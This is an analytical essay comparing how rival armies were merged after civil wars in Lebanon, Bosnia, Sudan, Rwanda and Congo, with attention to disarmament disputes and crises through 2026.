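Syria acted as the kind of outside protector that Walter recommends, but it helped its allies into the new order and kept its opponents out. Between 1991 and 1994 the army also sent 261 officers to train in Syria, compared with 171 in the United States and 75 in France and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016).

Syria still had good reasons to want an army that stayed out of politics. It had clashed with Aoun's troops and wanted to avoid doing so again, and a united Lebanese army could take over some of Syria's policing. Lord and Mouawad think Syrian control also kept Lebanese politicians from fighting over the army while it was being rebuilt.

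Hezbollah was also useful to Syria because it could keep up pressure on Israel without drawing the Syrian army into a war. In the 1990s it had 2,000 to 3,000 professional fighters. It paid them about $400 a month in 1992, when an ordinary soldier in the Lebanese army earned about $250, so pay gave them no reason to leave for the army.

Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000 removed the main justification for the exemption, but Hezbollah kept its weapons. By then Lebanese governments had come to accept an informal division of labour in which Hezbollah confronted Israel and the army handled internal security. They summed it up in the slogan "the army, the people, the resistance". Many Lebanese never accepted the arrangement, but it allowed their leaders to put off a decision they could not agree on.

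### What the mixed army would and would not do

Syria's control ended in 2005. After former prime minister Rafik Hariri was assassinated, huge crowds gathered in Beirut to demand that Syrian troops leave. The government ordered the army to stop the protesters from assembling, but the army refused. The Syrian troops left soon afterwards, and the Lebanese army stayed together without them.

The Lebanese army took only symbolic action against Israeli forces during the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). When it deployed in the south after the war, it had no political backing to disarm Hezbollah. Some of the army's Christian officers thought Hezbollah was the only force that could stand up to Israel.

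In 2007 the army did fight, for more than three months, to drive the jihadist group Fatah al-Islam out of Nahr al-Bared, a Palestinian refugee camp in northern Lebanon where the group had established itself. Gaub counts the battle as proof of the army's professionalism and cohesion. It does show that a mixed army could take heavy losses without breaking up. But no major Lebanese party fought for the other side, so the battle did not test whether soldiers would obey an order to fight their own community, the kind of order that had broken the army in 1983 and 1984.

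The closest thing to such a test came in May 2008, when Hezbollah and its allies took over parts of Beirut after the cabinet decided to dismantle Hezbollah's private communications network. They overpowered supporters of the mainly Sunni party that led the government. Army units stationed nearby did not intervene, and many civilians died.

Lord and Mouawad call this a success for the army's unity, because they believe intervention would have caused mass desertions. Many Lebanese see it as the army's worst failure since the civil war. The prediction of mass desertions is plausible, given what happened in 1984, but it comes partly from interviews with retired generals, who Lord and Mouawad admit may have exaggerated how united and logical their army was. Commanders also have a personal reason to offend nobody, since several have become president as compromise candidates, including Michel Sleiman,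 who commanded the army in May 2008.

The army called its conduct in both crises neutral, but staying out helped whichever side was stronger on the street. In 2005 that was the crowd demanding Syria's departure, and in 2008 it was Hezbollah, Syria's ally.

### The order to disarm Hezbollah

Hezbollah suffered heavy losses in its 2024 war with Israel, and in January 2025 parliament elected Joseph Aoun, the army commander, as president. He promised that only the state would bear arms. On 5 August 2025 the government announced that it would limit weapons to six official forces by the end of the year. Hezbollah replied that it would treat the decision "as if it does not exist" (Cruise, 2026, *Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street*).

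The new army commander, General Rodolphe Haykal, presented a plan on 5 September. The army would start south of the Litani River, near the Israeli border, and then clear the area between the Litani and the Awali River. After that it would move to Beirut, the Beqaa Valley and finally the rest of the country. The plan had no clear timetable. The five Shia ministers left the meeting as Haykal entered the room.

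The first stage went well, and the army declared it complete on 8 January 2026. Soldiers had destroyed so many weapons that they ran out of explosives. But Hezbollah had not resisted, and later fighting suggested that it had moved much of its heavy weaponry north of the Litani. Even so, Hezbollah reportedly needed ten days to reinforce the south when war came, so the army's work there had some effect. Hezbollah warned that seizing weapons elsewhere could start a civil war, and it refused to cooperate with the second stage.

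On 2 March 2026 Hezbollah fired on Israel in retaliation for the killing of Iran's supreme leader. Israel responded with heavy air strikes and later a ground invasion. By the ceasefire of 16 April, Lebanese authorities had counted more than 2,100 dead and 1.2 million displaced. The cabinet had banned Hezbollah's military activities on 2 March, but the army did not use force to impose the ban.

The war also made the order harder for Shia officers to accept. A senior officer told the Arab Reform Initiative that Israel's conduct had made them see disarming Hezbollah as "completely illegitimate". On 12 March a Lebanese newspaper printed a statement in which a group calling itself "Patriotic Officers" objected to any confrontation with forces resisting Israel. Nobody knows whether serving officers wrote it.

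Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework agreement on 26 June. Israel would withdraw gradually as the Lebanese army took over each zone and outsiders verified that Hezbollah had disarmed there. Hezbollah rejected the agreement and says it will not disarm while Israel occupies Lebanese land. Each side wants the other to go first. This is the commitment problem again, but here one party is a foreign state that can never join the merged army.

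Neither side has given the other much reason to trust it. Two days after the signing, Israeli forces blew up a large tunnel in the south and Lebanese media reported new strikes, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel detonates tunnel, strikes south Lebanon* (2026). On 21 July Israeli troops fired on Lebanese soldiers who were deploying under the agreement, saying the soldiers had entered Israel's security zone. In August Lebanon and Israel agreed on a shortlist of countries that might send troops to verify the disarmament, according to Gebeily's *Lebanon, Israel agree shortlist of countries that could send troops* (2026). The United Nations force in the south is leaving. In November the US ambassador was still urging Hezbollah to disarm "voluntarily", according to Arab News' *US ambassador presses Hezbollah to disarm 'voluntarily' as Lebanon weighs security* (2026).

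The state has used its courts more than its army. On 5 October 2026 the authorities stopped a truck carrying about half a tonne of explosives, which Hezbollah admitted were its own. The cabinet delayed the case, then on 1 December sent it to the Judicial Council, a state security court whose verdicts are final. Hezbollah's supporters blocked roads for four days, and a soldier died after a car struck him.

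Berri, whose appeal had split the army in 1984, did not join them. He is now speaker of parliament and still leads Amal. In October he had called the army "a red line", according to Naharnet's *All you need to know about Thursday's Cabinet session* (2026), and in December he kept his ministers in the government. Cruise considers this more important than the protests. Shia soldiers may also be less likely to desert if one of the two main Shia parties stays on the government's side. But Berri had advised against sending the case to the court, and Amal also rejected the June agreement, so he might not support an order to disarm Hezbollah by force.

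### Whom the army protects

In September 2026 the army still answered calls to disarm Hezbollah by force by saying that it feared a civil war, according to L'Orient-Le Jour's *L'armée libanaise peut-elle réellement désarmer le Hezbollah ?* (2026). It would also struggle for practical reasons. It has slightly fewer than 80,000 personnel, whose pay is worth about 30 percent of its value before the 2019 economic crisis, and many of them have second jobs. The United States has given the army more than $3 billion in military aid since 2006 but no heavy artillery.

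The Arab Reform Initiative expects a split in the army to do less damage today than it did in the civil war, because a mixed brigade cannot defect to a militia as a whole. This is probably right, but mixing also means that a commander can no longer choose a brigade with few Shia soldiers to fight Hezbollah, so doubts about an order could affect every unit at once.

The clearest benefit for each community is that the army, parts of which once shelled Beirut, is now unlikely to attack it. Mugabe needed a separate brigade to get around his mixed battalions. No Lebanese government since 1990 has created such a brigade or sent the army to war against a large community.

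The mixed army gives much less protection against anyone else. It did not defend government supporters in Beirut from Hezbollah in 2008, and it cannot defend the Shia of the south from Israel, which still holds about 6 percent of the country and strikes the south almost daily. Hezbollah uses this weakness to argue that it needs its weapons. That argument is weaker because the weapons have not kept the south safe, and Hezbollah's own attack in March 2026 brought on an invasion.

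The army is nevertheless popular. In a survey cited by Gaub, 75 percent of respondents agreed that "Lebanese trust their army", while 42 percent said the same of the state and its institutions. Agreement about the army was 65 percent among Maronites and 81 percent among Shia. In a book on Nigeria, Lebanon and Bosnia, Gaub argues that a mixed army often provides the impetus for peacemaking. The survey figures fit the idea that an army can unite people as a symbol even when it does little fighting. They are weaker evidence that the army makes anyone safer, because respondents were describing what Lebanese people in general believe, and none of them had to give up a weapon because they trusted the army.

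Avoiding conflict does not guarantee the army's cohesion either. Early in the civil war, politicians kept the army out of important decisions, and its officers' frustration helped break it up. The Arab Reform Initiative therefore wants the army to act, but only under a political settlement that links disarmament to an Israeli withdrawal and gives guarantees to the communities most affected.

Places in the army could be only a small part of those guarantees. Some 40,000 Hezbollah fighters may need to be demobilised. If they all joined the army, they would make up about a third of the enlarged force, all from one party and one sect. The army was able to take in a few thousand militiamen in the 1990s without upsetting its balance, but absorbing Hezbollah would upset it.

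## Bosnia: a single army built under outside pressure

Every side in Bosnia kept its own army after the war, whereas in Lebanon only one party did. The Bosnian war began in 1992 and ended with the Dayton agreement of December 1995. The rival armies did not become a single force until January 2006, so the merger cannot explain the first ten years of peace.

Three armies fought in the war. The largest consisted mainly of Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims). The Croatian Defence Council was mostly Croat, and the Army of Republika Srpska was Serb. The Bosniak and Croat armies also fought each other, on and off, until the Washington Agreement of March 1994.

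### Peace with separate armies

The Dayton agreement divided Bosnia into two largely self-governing "entities", the mostly Serb Republika Srpska and the mostly Bosniak and Croat Federation. Richard Holbrooke, the American diplomat who led the talks, later called the two opposing armies the agreement's most serious flaw. *The Orao Affair*, by Elliot Short, quotes him explaining that a single army was ruled out because NATO would not accept a duty to disarm the parties.

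The new constitution barred each entity from threatening the other or sending troops into the other's territory without consent. It did not assign control of the armies, and any power it did not assign belonged to the entities, so each set up its own defence ministry. The only national body for military affairs had no power and did not meet until 1998.

The United States also armed one side, the Federation. Under the Train and Equip programme, which began in May 1996, the Federation received tanks, artillery, helicopters and American instructors. James Pardew, who ran the programme, said that if anybody wanted a fight in future, "it will be more than fair". By 1998 the Federation's military budget was almost six times that of Republika Srpska, whose main tank was a 1940s design. Rohan Maxwell, a former Canadian army engineer who worked on the later reform and then advised NATO in Sarajevo,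 told Short that the Serb army was still on "the old system, and quite proud of it". He thought the army may have realised it was outgunned.

According to the theory in the opening section, such a large shift in power could have pushed the Serbs to fight before it was complete. They didn't, probably because they had been close to defeat in 1995 and because a NATO-led force was now enforcing the ceasefire. Train and Equip may also have reassured the Bosniaks, who had asked for it at Dayton, by helping them feel safe without having to share an army with the Serbs.

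The Federation's army was itself a shallow merger. It had three Bosniak corps and one Croat corps, and the two groups served together only at headquarters. The two parts kept separate equipment, supply systems and bank accounts, and left their joint account almost empty. Croatia supplied 83 percent of the Croat part's money.

This army nearly broke up in 2001. After losing ground in an election, the main Croat party, the HDZ, left the Federation's institutions, tried to set up Croat self-rule, and asked Croat soldiers to refuse orders from non-Croats. Many took the Federation's badge off their uniforms, and some officers received money from a Croat bank for leaving their posts. The crisis ended after international investigators targeted the bank and Croatia's foreign ministry declared its support for Bosnia's institutions. The shared headquarters had done little to make Croat soldiers loyal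 to the Federation, and outsiders had to cut off the walkout's money and political support.

### The scandal that opened the way

By then neither entity could afford its army. Bosnia had cut its forces from an estimated 430,000 at the end of the war to 34,000, but was still spending about 6 percent of its national income on them. Foreign auditors warned that by 2002 the Federation could pay only one in three of its soldiers, and Republika Srpska two in three.

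The prospect of joining NATO's Partnership for Peace gave Bosnia a reason to reform its defences. The Partnership was a programme of military cooperation and a first step towards NATO membership. Croatia joined it in 2000, and the next year Serbia's new government showed interest and Bosnia's Presidency asked to join. NATO wanted Bosnia to have a national defence ministry and a national chain of command, but did not insist on a single army. *State building and post-conflict demilitarization* (Barakat and Zyck, 2009) reports that in 2002 most observers thought a single army unrealistic for the foreseeable future. That year NATO's secretary general agreed to drop defence reform as a condition for joining the Partnership.

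Paddy Ashdown, a British politician, became High Representative in May 2002. The High Representative oversees the Dayton settlement for foreign governments and since 1997 has been able to dismiss Bosnian officials and impose laws. Ashdown wanted a single army regardless of what NATO required, and told Short, "I decided I was a better judge of what was possible." But in May 2002 the Serb member of the Presidency vetoed a law to reorganise the armies at national level.

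In September 2002 the American embassy said that a company in Bosnia might be supplying Iraq's military, in breach of a United Nations embargo. The company was Orao, an aircraft repair firm in Republika Srpska. The Serb defence ministry was already investigating and reported the next day that it had found no evidence. In October NATO-led troops searched Orao's premises and found a letter, dated two weeks after the embassy's first warning, about further shipments of engine parts for Iraqi fighter jets.

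All of Bosnia now risked sanctions for something one entity had done. The Serb defence minister and the army's chief of staff resigned. Mirko Šarović, the Serb member of the Presidency, who had chaired the council that oversaw the deal, resigned in April 2003. Ashdown had been preparing to dismiss him, although the Bosniak member warned that a dismissal could destabilise the country. The same month, foreign inspectors found that a Serb military intelligence unit had been spying on international organisations and the Federation's army.

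Ashdown abolished the Serb defence council, removed the words "sovereignty" and "independence" from Republika Srpska's constitution, and appointed a Defence Reform Commission. James Locher, a former US assistant secretary of defence, chaired the commission, which included members from both entities.

### Two commissions

The first commission put the two armies under a national ministry and a Joint Staff but left them separate. The Presidency could give operational orders, while the entities still ran personnel, supplies and training. In October 2004, Locher and Donley (2004) called Bosnia's recent progress on security remarkable. By the end of the year the entities were resisting even the limited powers the national ministry had gained, according to the Defence Reform Commission's *AFBIH* (2005).

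In December 2004 NATO's secretary general asked for more. He linked the reform to another condition for joining the Partnership, cooperation with the international court trying war crimes from the former Yugoslavia. He wrote that to meet this condition, the entities would have to hand their remaining military powers to the state. Ashdown gave the commission a new mandate, with Bosnia's defence minister, Nikola Radovanović, and NATO's Raffi Gregorian as co-chairmen.

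Even this mandate did not require the entities to give up their armies. Gregorian told Short that it called for shared systems for personnel and pay, and that Serb leaders asked for changes thorough enough to qualify Bosnia for NATO. He said each round of reform was "incredibly painful" for them politically, so they preferred to get it over with. Gregorian had led the process and had reason to present its result as something the Serbs wanted. Licklider lists Bosnia among the mergers that local leaders opposed. Both accounts could be true if the Serbs would have preferred no reform but, once it seemed unavoidable, wanted only one more round.

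The terms may also have made it easier for the Serbs to agree. In 2003 the Serb army had 6,500 of the country's roughly 20,500 professional and conscript soldiers, just under a third, and most of its equipment was worse than the Federation's. The merger gave the Serbs a third of the infantry battalions, a third of the most senior posts and a veto over the army's use. Their greater loss was symbolic, because many Serbs saw their army as the founder and protector of Republika Srpska. The Croats gained most on paper, going from one of the Federation army's four corps to a third of the new army's infantry.

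Short argues that the Orao affair was the key to the merger. It removed several Serb leaders who might have blocked reform, and it gave Ashdown support abroad that he had lacked. But the commission appointed because of Orao kept the armies separate, and the decision to unite them came more than two years later, after the dispute over the war crimes court. Orao made reform possible, but the merger also required NATO's later demands and perhaps the Serbs' wish to avoid a third round.

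Parliament passed the new defence law in 2005, and the entities' defence ministries and commands closed on 1 January 2006. Bosnia joined the Partnership for Peace that December.

### Separate battalions under a shared command

Bosnia's army integrates by unit, as Sudan's did after 1972, but puts the units under a joint command. The commission's design mixes the three communities at the top and keeps them mostly apart in the infantry.

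| Level | Who serves there |
|---|---|
| Presidency | One Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, who must agree |
| Defence minister | Two deputies, with all three communities represented |
| Heads of the Joint Staff, Operational Command and Support Command | Each has two deputies, with all three communities represented |
| Brigade headquarters | Staff from several regiments |
| Infantry battalions | Soldiers from one regiment |
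| Artillery, engineers and signals | Mixed, with a minimum number from each community |

The Operational Command controls the fighting units, and the Support Command handles personnel, supplies and training. Each of the three top military posts must go to a different community. The commission removed an earlier link between these posts and the minister's ethnicity, which had meant that a change of government could force a reshuffle of the generals.

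Below them are three infantry brigades, with headquarters in Banja Luka, Tuzla and Mostar, as well as a support brigade and an aviation brigade. The three wartime armies became three regiments of three battalions each. Each infantry brigade has one battalion from each regiment, so its commander leads a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb battalion.

The regiments command no soldiers. A regimental headquarters has fewer than ten people, who look after a museum, ceremonies and regimental history. Soldiers wear the regiment's badge on the left arm and Bosnia's flag on the right. Recruits can apply to any regiment, and the army cannot place them in one against their wishes. In principle a Bosniak could join the Serb regiment, but Krebs and Licklider found that the units were still organised by nationality.

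The commission planned for 9,000 to 10,000 full-time soldiers and a reserve half that size. *Unifying the Armed Forces of BH* (2019) puts the army at about 10,500 in 2016. The Presidency sets each community's share of the whole force, taking account of the last census and the army's needs, so these shares are more open to dispute than the equal division of senior posts.

The separate battalions leave each community with some ability to defend itself. The plan stationed the Serb regiment in Republika Srpska and the other two in the Federation. It also let battalions store their own weapons, including mortars and anti-tank weapons, at their bases. A Serb battalion could therefore change sides as a working unit, as a Lebanese army brigade did in 1984.

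Republika Srpska would now find it much harder to fight a long war. The artillery, engineers and signals are in mixed units, and supplies come through a shared command. It no longer has a defence ministry, conscripts or the 20,000 reservists it had before the merger. I think these losses did more to prevent another war between armies than contact between soldiers of different communities, which is limited in the infantry.

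### Who can use the army

In an internal crisis, the Presidency would command the army, and all three members would have to agree to deploy it. The Serb member could therefore block deployment if Republika Srpska tried to secede. Parliament can declare a state of emergency only if the Presidency asks it to, and the defence law forbids using the army for political purposes.

This strongly protects against what destroyed ZIPRA in Zimbabwe, where one party turned the state's forces on its former partner. Bosnia's defence law also bans military forces outside the joint army, so a leader could not legally create something like Mugabe's 5 Brigade. But the ban does not cover the police. Republika Srpska has its own armed police force, which it could use against the state, although the state has given up the option of using its army against an entity.

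The army's other tasks are less divisive. They include peace operations abroad, mine clearance and help after natural disasters, though the Presidency must approve the use of troops for disaster relief too. Bosnian soldiers had already served in Iraq and Eritrea before the merger was complete. The commission thought mine-clearing units would be especially useful to NATO, whose members had few of them.

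Balkan Diskurs' *Bosnia's Defense Reform* (2017) reported that many people considered the reform one of the country's most successful postwar laws, while expecting the remaining problems to take many more years to solve. Krebs and Licklider were less impressed, calling the army "politically irrelevant". That is a weakness if the army is supposed to hold the country together, but it also means that no community needs to fear the army, which was much of the purpose of the veto.

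An entity can weaken the army without leaving it, because its politicians can hold up the national budget. According to OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), budgets for national institutions have barely changed in more than a decade despite inflation, and defence and security are among the areas that have suffered most.

### Republika Srpska's crisis of 2025

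Milorad Dodik, the most powerful politician in Republika Srpska, had threatened to break up the army before. In October 2021 he announced that Republika Srpska would take over the barracks on its territory, as Slovenia had done when it left Yugoslavia in 1991. He promised that this would be peaceful, although BIRN (2021) noted that dozens of people died in Slovenia. Dodik also claimed that a survey showed strong support among Serb soldiers for joining a Serb army, but he had good reason to exaggerate that support.

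That December, Republika Srpska's assembly voted to take back control of defence, security, the courts and taxation. The defence publisher Janes reported that Dodik had also proposed halving the joint army to 5,000 because, he said, Croats and Serbs were not filling their quotas. If he was right about the quotas, the army faced a slower threat than secession, because Serbs and Croats could lose their place in it by not enlisting.

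The next crisis began on 26 February 2025, when a national court sentenced Dodik, then Republika Srpska's president, to a year in prison and banned him from office for six years. He had refused to carry out the High Representative's decisions. OHR's *Sixty-seventh report of the High Representative* (2025) called what followed an "extraordinary crisis". On 7 March Dodik urged Serbs to leave the national police and courts and work for Republika Srpska, promising them the same rank and at least the same pay, according to Daily Sabah's *Dodik urges Serbs to leave Bosnia-Herzegovina's federal police, judiciary* (2025). Six days later the assembly adopted a draft constitution that provided for a separate army and a right to self-determination, according to Kurtic's *Legislature of Bosnia's Serb-led entity adopts controversial draft constitution* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Dodik’s Defiant Secessionist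 Constitution* (2025) called the draft one of the most drastic attempts yet to use legal reform against Bosnia's constitutional order.

*A Dangerous Standoff*, by the London think tank RUSI, found that Serb civil servants and officials had not followed Dodik out of the national institutions in large numbers. It also noted that the Serb opposition was arguing effectively that Dodik was risking the economy and Republika Srpska's autonomy to save himself. The army proposed in the draft constitution was never created.

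The joint army stayed together, but nobody gave it an order that would have tested its loyalty. Dodik's appeal of 7 March was to police and court staff. The most dangerous moment, on the evening of 23 April, involved Republika Srpska's police, whom the main Bosniak party accused of an "armed rebellion", according to the Bosnian news agency FENA (2025). The merger did not include the police, so it had done nothing to reduce this danger.

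Some incidents raised doubts about Serb soldiers' loyalties. On 12 May Dodik and two other Serb leaders entered the Kozara barracks in Banja Luka, although the national defence minister, Zukan Helez, had forbidden it. They had come to mark the anniversary of the wartime Serb army, which is also the official day of the Serb regiment (Jakupović 2025, *Minister Helez vows criminal charges after RS officials enter military barracks*). Those in charge of the barracks evidently did not keep them out. Helez's Serb deputy, Goganović, defended the event and said the crisis was political rather than a security matter (SRNA, *Goganović*).

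In another dispute with Helez, Goganović said Dodik did not need to meet the minister because Serb generals, among others, already told him what he needed to know about the defence system (SRNA's *Goganović responds to Helez*). SRNA is Republika Srpska's official news agency, and Goganović was trying to embarrass a political opponent. If the claim is true, generals in the joint army were reporting informally to the leader of one entity while he was defying the state.

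In December 2025 Serb members of the army stayed away from its twentieth anniversary ceremony because representatives of Kosovo, which Serbia does not recognise as a state, were attending (The Geopost, *Serbian officers boycott Bosnia and Herzegovina Armed Forces ceremony*, 2025). The boycott was far less serious than the Croat walkout of 2001, when officers took money to leave their posts.

### From the courtroom to the 2026 election

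The immediate crisis eased through the courts and elections. Dodik's prison sentence was changed to a fine, and the election commission ended his presidency on 6 August 2025, according to a resolution of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. In October the Serb assembly cancelled several of the laws that had challenged the state. Siniša Karan, from the ruling coalition, narrowly won the election to replace Dodik after officials annulled the results at 136 polling stations over fraud.

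Dodik still leads his party, and in April 2026 he again spoke of a permanent union with Serbia. The regiments are now disputed too. In July a bill in Republika Srpska proposed making it a crime to display the symbols of the wartime Bosniak army. Ćamil Duraković, one of the entity's vice-presidents, said this contradicted the defence law, which makes one of the current army's three regiments responsible for preserving the Bosniak force's heritage (FENA, *Duraković*, 2026).

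The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, resigned in June under pressure from the Trump administration, and the American diplomat Louis Crishock temporarily replaced him, according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026). Britain's ambassador to the United Nations noted in Federalna's *UŽIVO* (2026) that the general election of 4 October passed peacefully.

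### What the European peacekeepers added

EUFOR, the European Union's military force in Bosnia, took over from NATO's in December 2004, before the merger. Foreign troops have been in the country ever since Dayton, so it is hard to say how much of the peace since 2006 is due to the joint army.

*EUFOR-ovo pojačanje zbog novih tenzija u BiH* (Biber 2025) reports that EUFOR brought in extra soldiers from the Czech Republic, Italy and Romania in March 2025. They could help in ways the joint army could not, since the Serb member of the Presidency has no veto over them. In his 2026 report, Schmidt credits EUFOR with a stabilising role, but he worked closely with the force and wanted it to stay, so his opinion isn't independent evidence. Nobody can know whether Dodik would have gone further without EUFOR. The weak response to his appeal and the Serb opposition's campaign would have held him back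 in any case.

The Defence Reform Commission had expected a single army to make foreign military supervision unnecessary. Instead, EUFOR became one of the army's regular partners. Sarajevo Times' *EUFOR and the Armed Forces of Bosnia and Herzegovina Strengthen Cooperation* (2026) reports that the two sign a cooperation plan every year, most recently in August. EUFOR's commander also attended the ceremony for the army's twenty-first anniversary in December (Sarajevo Times, *EUFOR Congratulates the Armed Forces of BiH on Their 21st Anniversary*, 2026).

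The outside guarantee has to be renewed every year. The UN Security Council unanimously extended EUFOR's authorisation for another twelve months on 30 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force* (2026). Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the next extension.

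## Sudan, Rwanda, Congo and Syria: when the merger is itself fought over

Bosnia merged its armies while foreign troops were in the country and kept each community's infantry in its own battalions, so nobody had much reason to fear the merger. In Sudan, Rwanda, Congo and Syria, the merger or the prospect of one gave people a reason to fight. Combining two armies shifts power from one group of commanders to another, and both groups can usually see who will lose. Two sides may agree that the country should eventually have one army and still go to war over how soon to merge and who commands in the meantime.

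### Sudan's southern battalions

The Addis Ababa agreement of 1972 ended a long war between Sudan's government and the Anya Nya, rebels from the south. It gave the south its own regional government and the army a Southern Command of 12,000 soldiers, half of them southerners. The former rebels mostly served in their own battalions close to home. Outsiders played no part in building this army, according to Licklider, and the peace lasted eleven years.

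The battalions protected the south's autonomy, because a government that tried to take it back would face trained southern soldiers already there. This also gave Khartoum a reason to want them moved out of the south. Some southern soldiers mutinied in 1975 and 1976, partly because they feared a transfer to the north, but neither mutiny restarted the war.

In early 1983 President Gaafar Nimeiri's government ordered southern troops to move north. The garrison at Bor, which was also in a dispute over pay, refused, and the army attacked it in May. The mutineers escaped to Ethiopia, where John Garang, a former Anya Nya officer who had become a colonel in the merged army, organised them into the Sudan People's Liberation Army. The new war lasted until 2005.

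Krebs and Licklider find it ironic that the war followed a bold attempt to deepen the merger and strengthen the central state, since peacebuilders usually blame renewed war on too little integration. They think the same political conditions determine both how far a merger goes and whether peace lasts, so they don't treat the merger as the underlying cause. Much of the Sudanese evidence supports this view. In June 1983 Nimeiri divided the southern region into three weaker ones, and in September he imposed Islamic law on the whole country. The mutinies of the 1970s, when the south's autonomy was still fairly secure, had stayed local.

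But the fighting at Bor came before either of those decrees. Southerners valued their battalions because of the dispute over autonomy, but the shooting started when it did because of the attempt to move those battalions. This suggests that starting with separate units and mixing them later is dangerous, because a minority ordered to mix learns that it is about to lose its protection while it still has the means to resist.

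### Two years or ten

Forty years after Bor, Sudan's army was trying to absorb a force that the state had created. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of militias that an earlier government had armed to fight rebels in Darfur, in the west. General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, led the RSF and was deputy to the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, in the military leadership that took over in 2019. In December 2022 both men signed a framework agreement with civilian politicians that promised a civilian government and a single professional army.

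The army and the RSF could not agree on how long the merger should take. Hemedti wanted ten years and the army's general staff wanted two, Ahmed Soliman of Chatham House told Hassan (2023) in *Resolving Sudan’s crisis means removing those fighting*. RUSI's *‘Eating Their Young’* gives the same figures. The New Arab's *The deadly power struggle between Sudan's rival generals* puts the army's demand at little more than a year, and Rasanah's *The Sudanese Army and the Rapid Support Forces* puts it at six months. In all four accounts, the RSF wanted about a decade. The UN envoy, Volker Perthes, suggested five years, and both generals refused.

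How much each side would gain from a five-year compromise depended on who would command the RSF in the meantime. Hemedti wanted the RSF to answer to a civilian head of state until the merger was complete, while the army wanted it under Burhan. A new civilian leader would have had no troops of his own, so Hemedti would have kept an independent army for five years. If Burhan had been in command, the army could have dismissed RSF commanders or broken up their units from the first month, regardless of the timetable. According to RUSI, the negotiators accepted Hemedti's proposal, and the army's senior officers objected that it would extend the RSF's influence at the army's expense.

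The army also wanted to review RSF officers' ranks after the merger, but the RSF wanted them left as they were, Rasanah reports. Hemedti demanded the dismissal of 800 army officers. The army told the RSF to stop recruiting, although both were signing up men in Darfur.

RSF recruitment made a slow merger more dangerous for the army. The International Institute for Strategic Studies put the army at about 100,000 and the RSF at 40,000, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Sudan’s military rivals fight to the death over the spoils*. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *The Conflict between the Sudanese Army and the RSF* says Hemedti had built the RSF up to some 100,000 fighters, with artillery and armoured vehicles. If the RSF was growing even roughly that fast, ten years would give it time to overtake Burhan's army. The same study says the army felt it had to bring the RSF under control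 before it handed the government to civilians. Hemedti, however, stood to lose his own army if the merger was quick.

A workshop on military reform in late March 2023 ended without recommendations because the participants still disagreed about the timetable and the command. On 1 April the parties postponed signing the final agreement until 6 April, then missed that date. On 12 April, Hemedti sent RSF troops to surround the Merowe airbase in the north, according to The Real News Network's *As army and Rapid Support Forces battle it out*. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on the morning of 15 April, and each side accused the other of starting it. By 21 May the United Nations had counted at least 705 dead, according to Security Council Report's *June 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023).

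The rivalry predated the merger. Soliman writes that Burhan and Hemedti controlled large armies and much of the economy, and had cooperated for over three years because neither wanted civilian rule. He adds that Islamists in the army's leadership would not accept a unified force under civilians on any timetable, since they expected it to weaken them and strengthen Hemedti. But for those three years Burhan and Hemedti had been able to avoid deciding which of them would serve under the other. The framework agreement required them to decide by a fixed date, and both moved troops as the date approached.

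The war has since made a merger far harder. In March 2025 the army announced that it had regained the whole capital, and ACLED judged in *Two years of war in Sudan* (2025) that the army had gained the upper hand. That October the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur.

### Rwanda before and after the genocide

In Rwanda, opponents within the army rejected a merger before it began. The government, dominated by the Hutu majority, had been fighting the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) since 1990. The RPF's members were mostly Tutsi, from families that had fled to Uganda and other neighbouring countries. In August 1993 the two sides signed a peace agreement at Arusha in Tanzania.

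The Arusha agreement provided for a combined army and gendarmerie of 19,000. The government would supply 60 percent of the soldiers and the RPF 40 percent, and they would divide the command posts equally, down to the battalion. The government's army had grown to around 30,000 men during the war, but its share of the new force would be only 11,400, so well over half of its soldiers would have lost their jobs. Its officers would have had to give up half the commands to an enemy that had not defeated them and whose supporters came mainly from a small minority of the population.

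These terms gave the RPF the kind of protection that Nkomo never obtained for ZIPRA in Zimbabwe. But the people who stood to lose from the terms, and so had a reason to wreck the agreement, still commanded the army. On 6 April 1994 unknown attackers shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane. Hardliners then took control and killed politicians who supported the agreement, and soldiers and militias murdered more than half a million people, most of them Tutsi.

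Licklider thinks the army terms were one important factor in the rejection of Arusha, and concludes that the mere threat of a merger might cause a civil war. It is hard to say how much the army terms mattered, because Arusha also gave the RPF seats in the cabinet and allowed Tutsi refugees to return, and extremists hated those terms too. A quarrel over army posts also cannot explain why the killers set out to exterminate civilians. But the army terms help explain why so many officers had no interest in saving the peace.

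The RPF won the war in July 1994. Its army later took in roughly 50,000 former enemies, including some who had been involved in the genocide. New members went through *ingando*, a camp that combined re-education with political indoctrination. Veterans of both sides solved problems together in workshops and discussed the past at length to form a common Rwandan identity. In several of the other merged armies Licklider compared, former fighters generally avoided talking about the war.

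Licklider calls the result a major success. The army went on to fight Hutu guerrillas at home and in Congo, and he considers fighting one's own former side among the hardest tests of a merged army. The *ingando* camps may have helped, though there is no similar army without them for comparison. The RPF's victory probably mattered more. The Arusha agreement would have taken half the commands from officers who could still fight to keep them. After July 1994 the former soldiers had no army left to withhold from a merger, and the RPF could admit them at its own pace, into posts it chose, without giving up control. There were no terms to negotiate, so neither side could gain by attacking before they took effect.

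This arrangement did little to protect the Hutu as a group, because the victors kept command. In their later comparison, Krebs and Licklider put Rwanda among the four countries where the merger was shallow and serious violence resumed. Both verdicts are defensible, because one is about whether the army could fight as a single force and the other is about how widely the two sides shared it and whether the country stayed at peace. Much of the defeated army had never joined and had fled across the border into Zaire, which became the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1997.

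### Congo: a new post after each mutiny

Rwanda invaded Congo in 1996 and again in 1998, partly to destroy that defeated army, and it backed Congolese rebels who came to control much of the east. A settlement in 2002 and 2003 brought the main armed groups into a transitional government and a new national army. Krebs and Licklider argue that the settlement was possible only because integration was weak, and that the groups' leaders signed because they did not expect to lose their forces.

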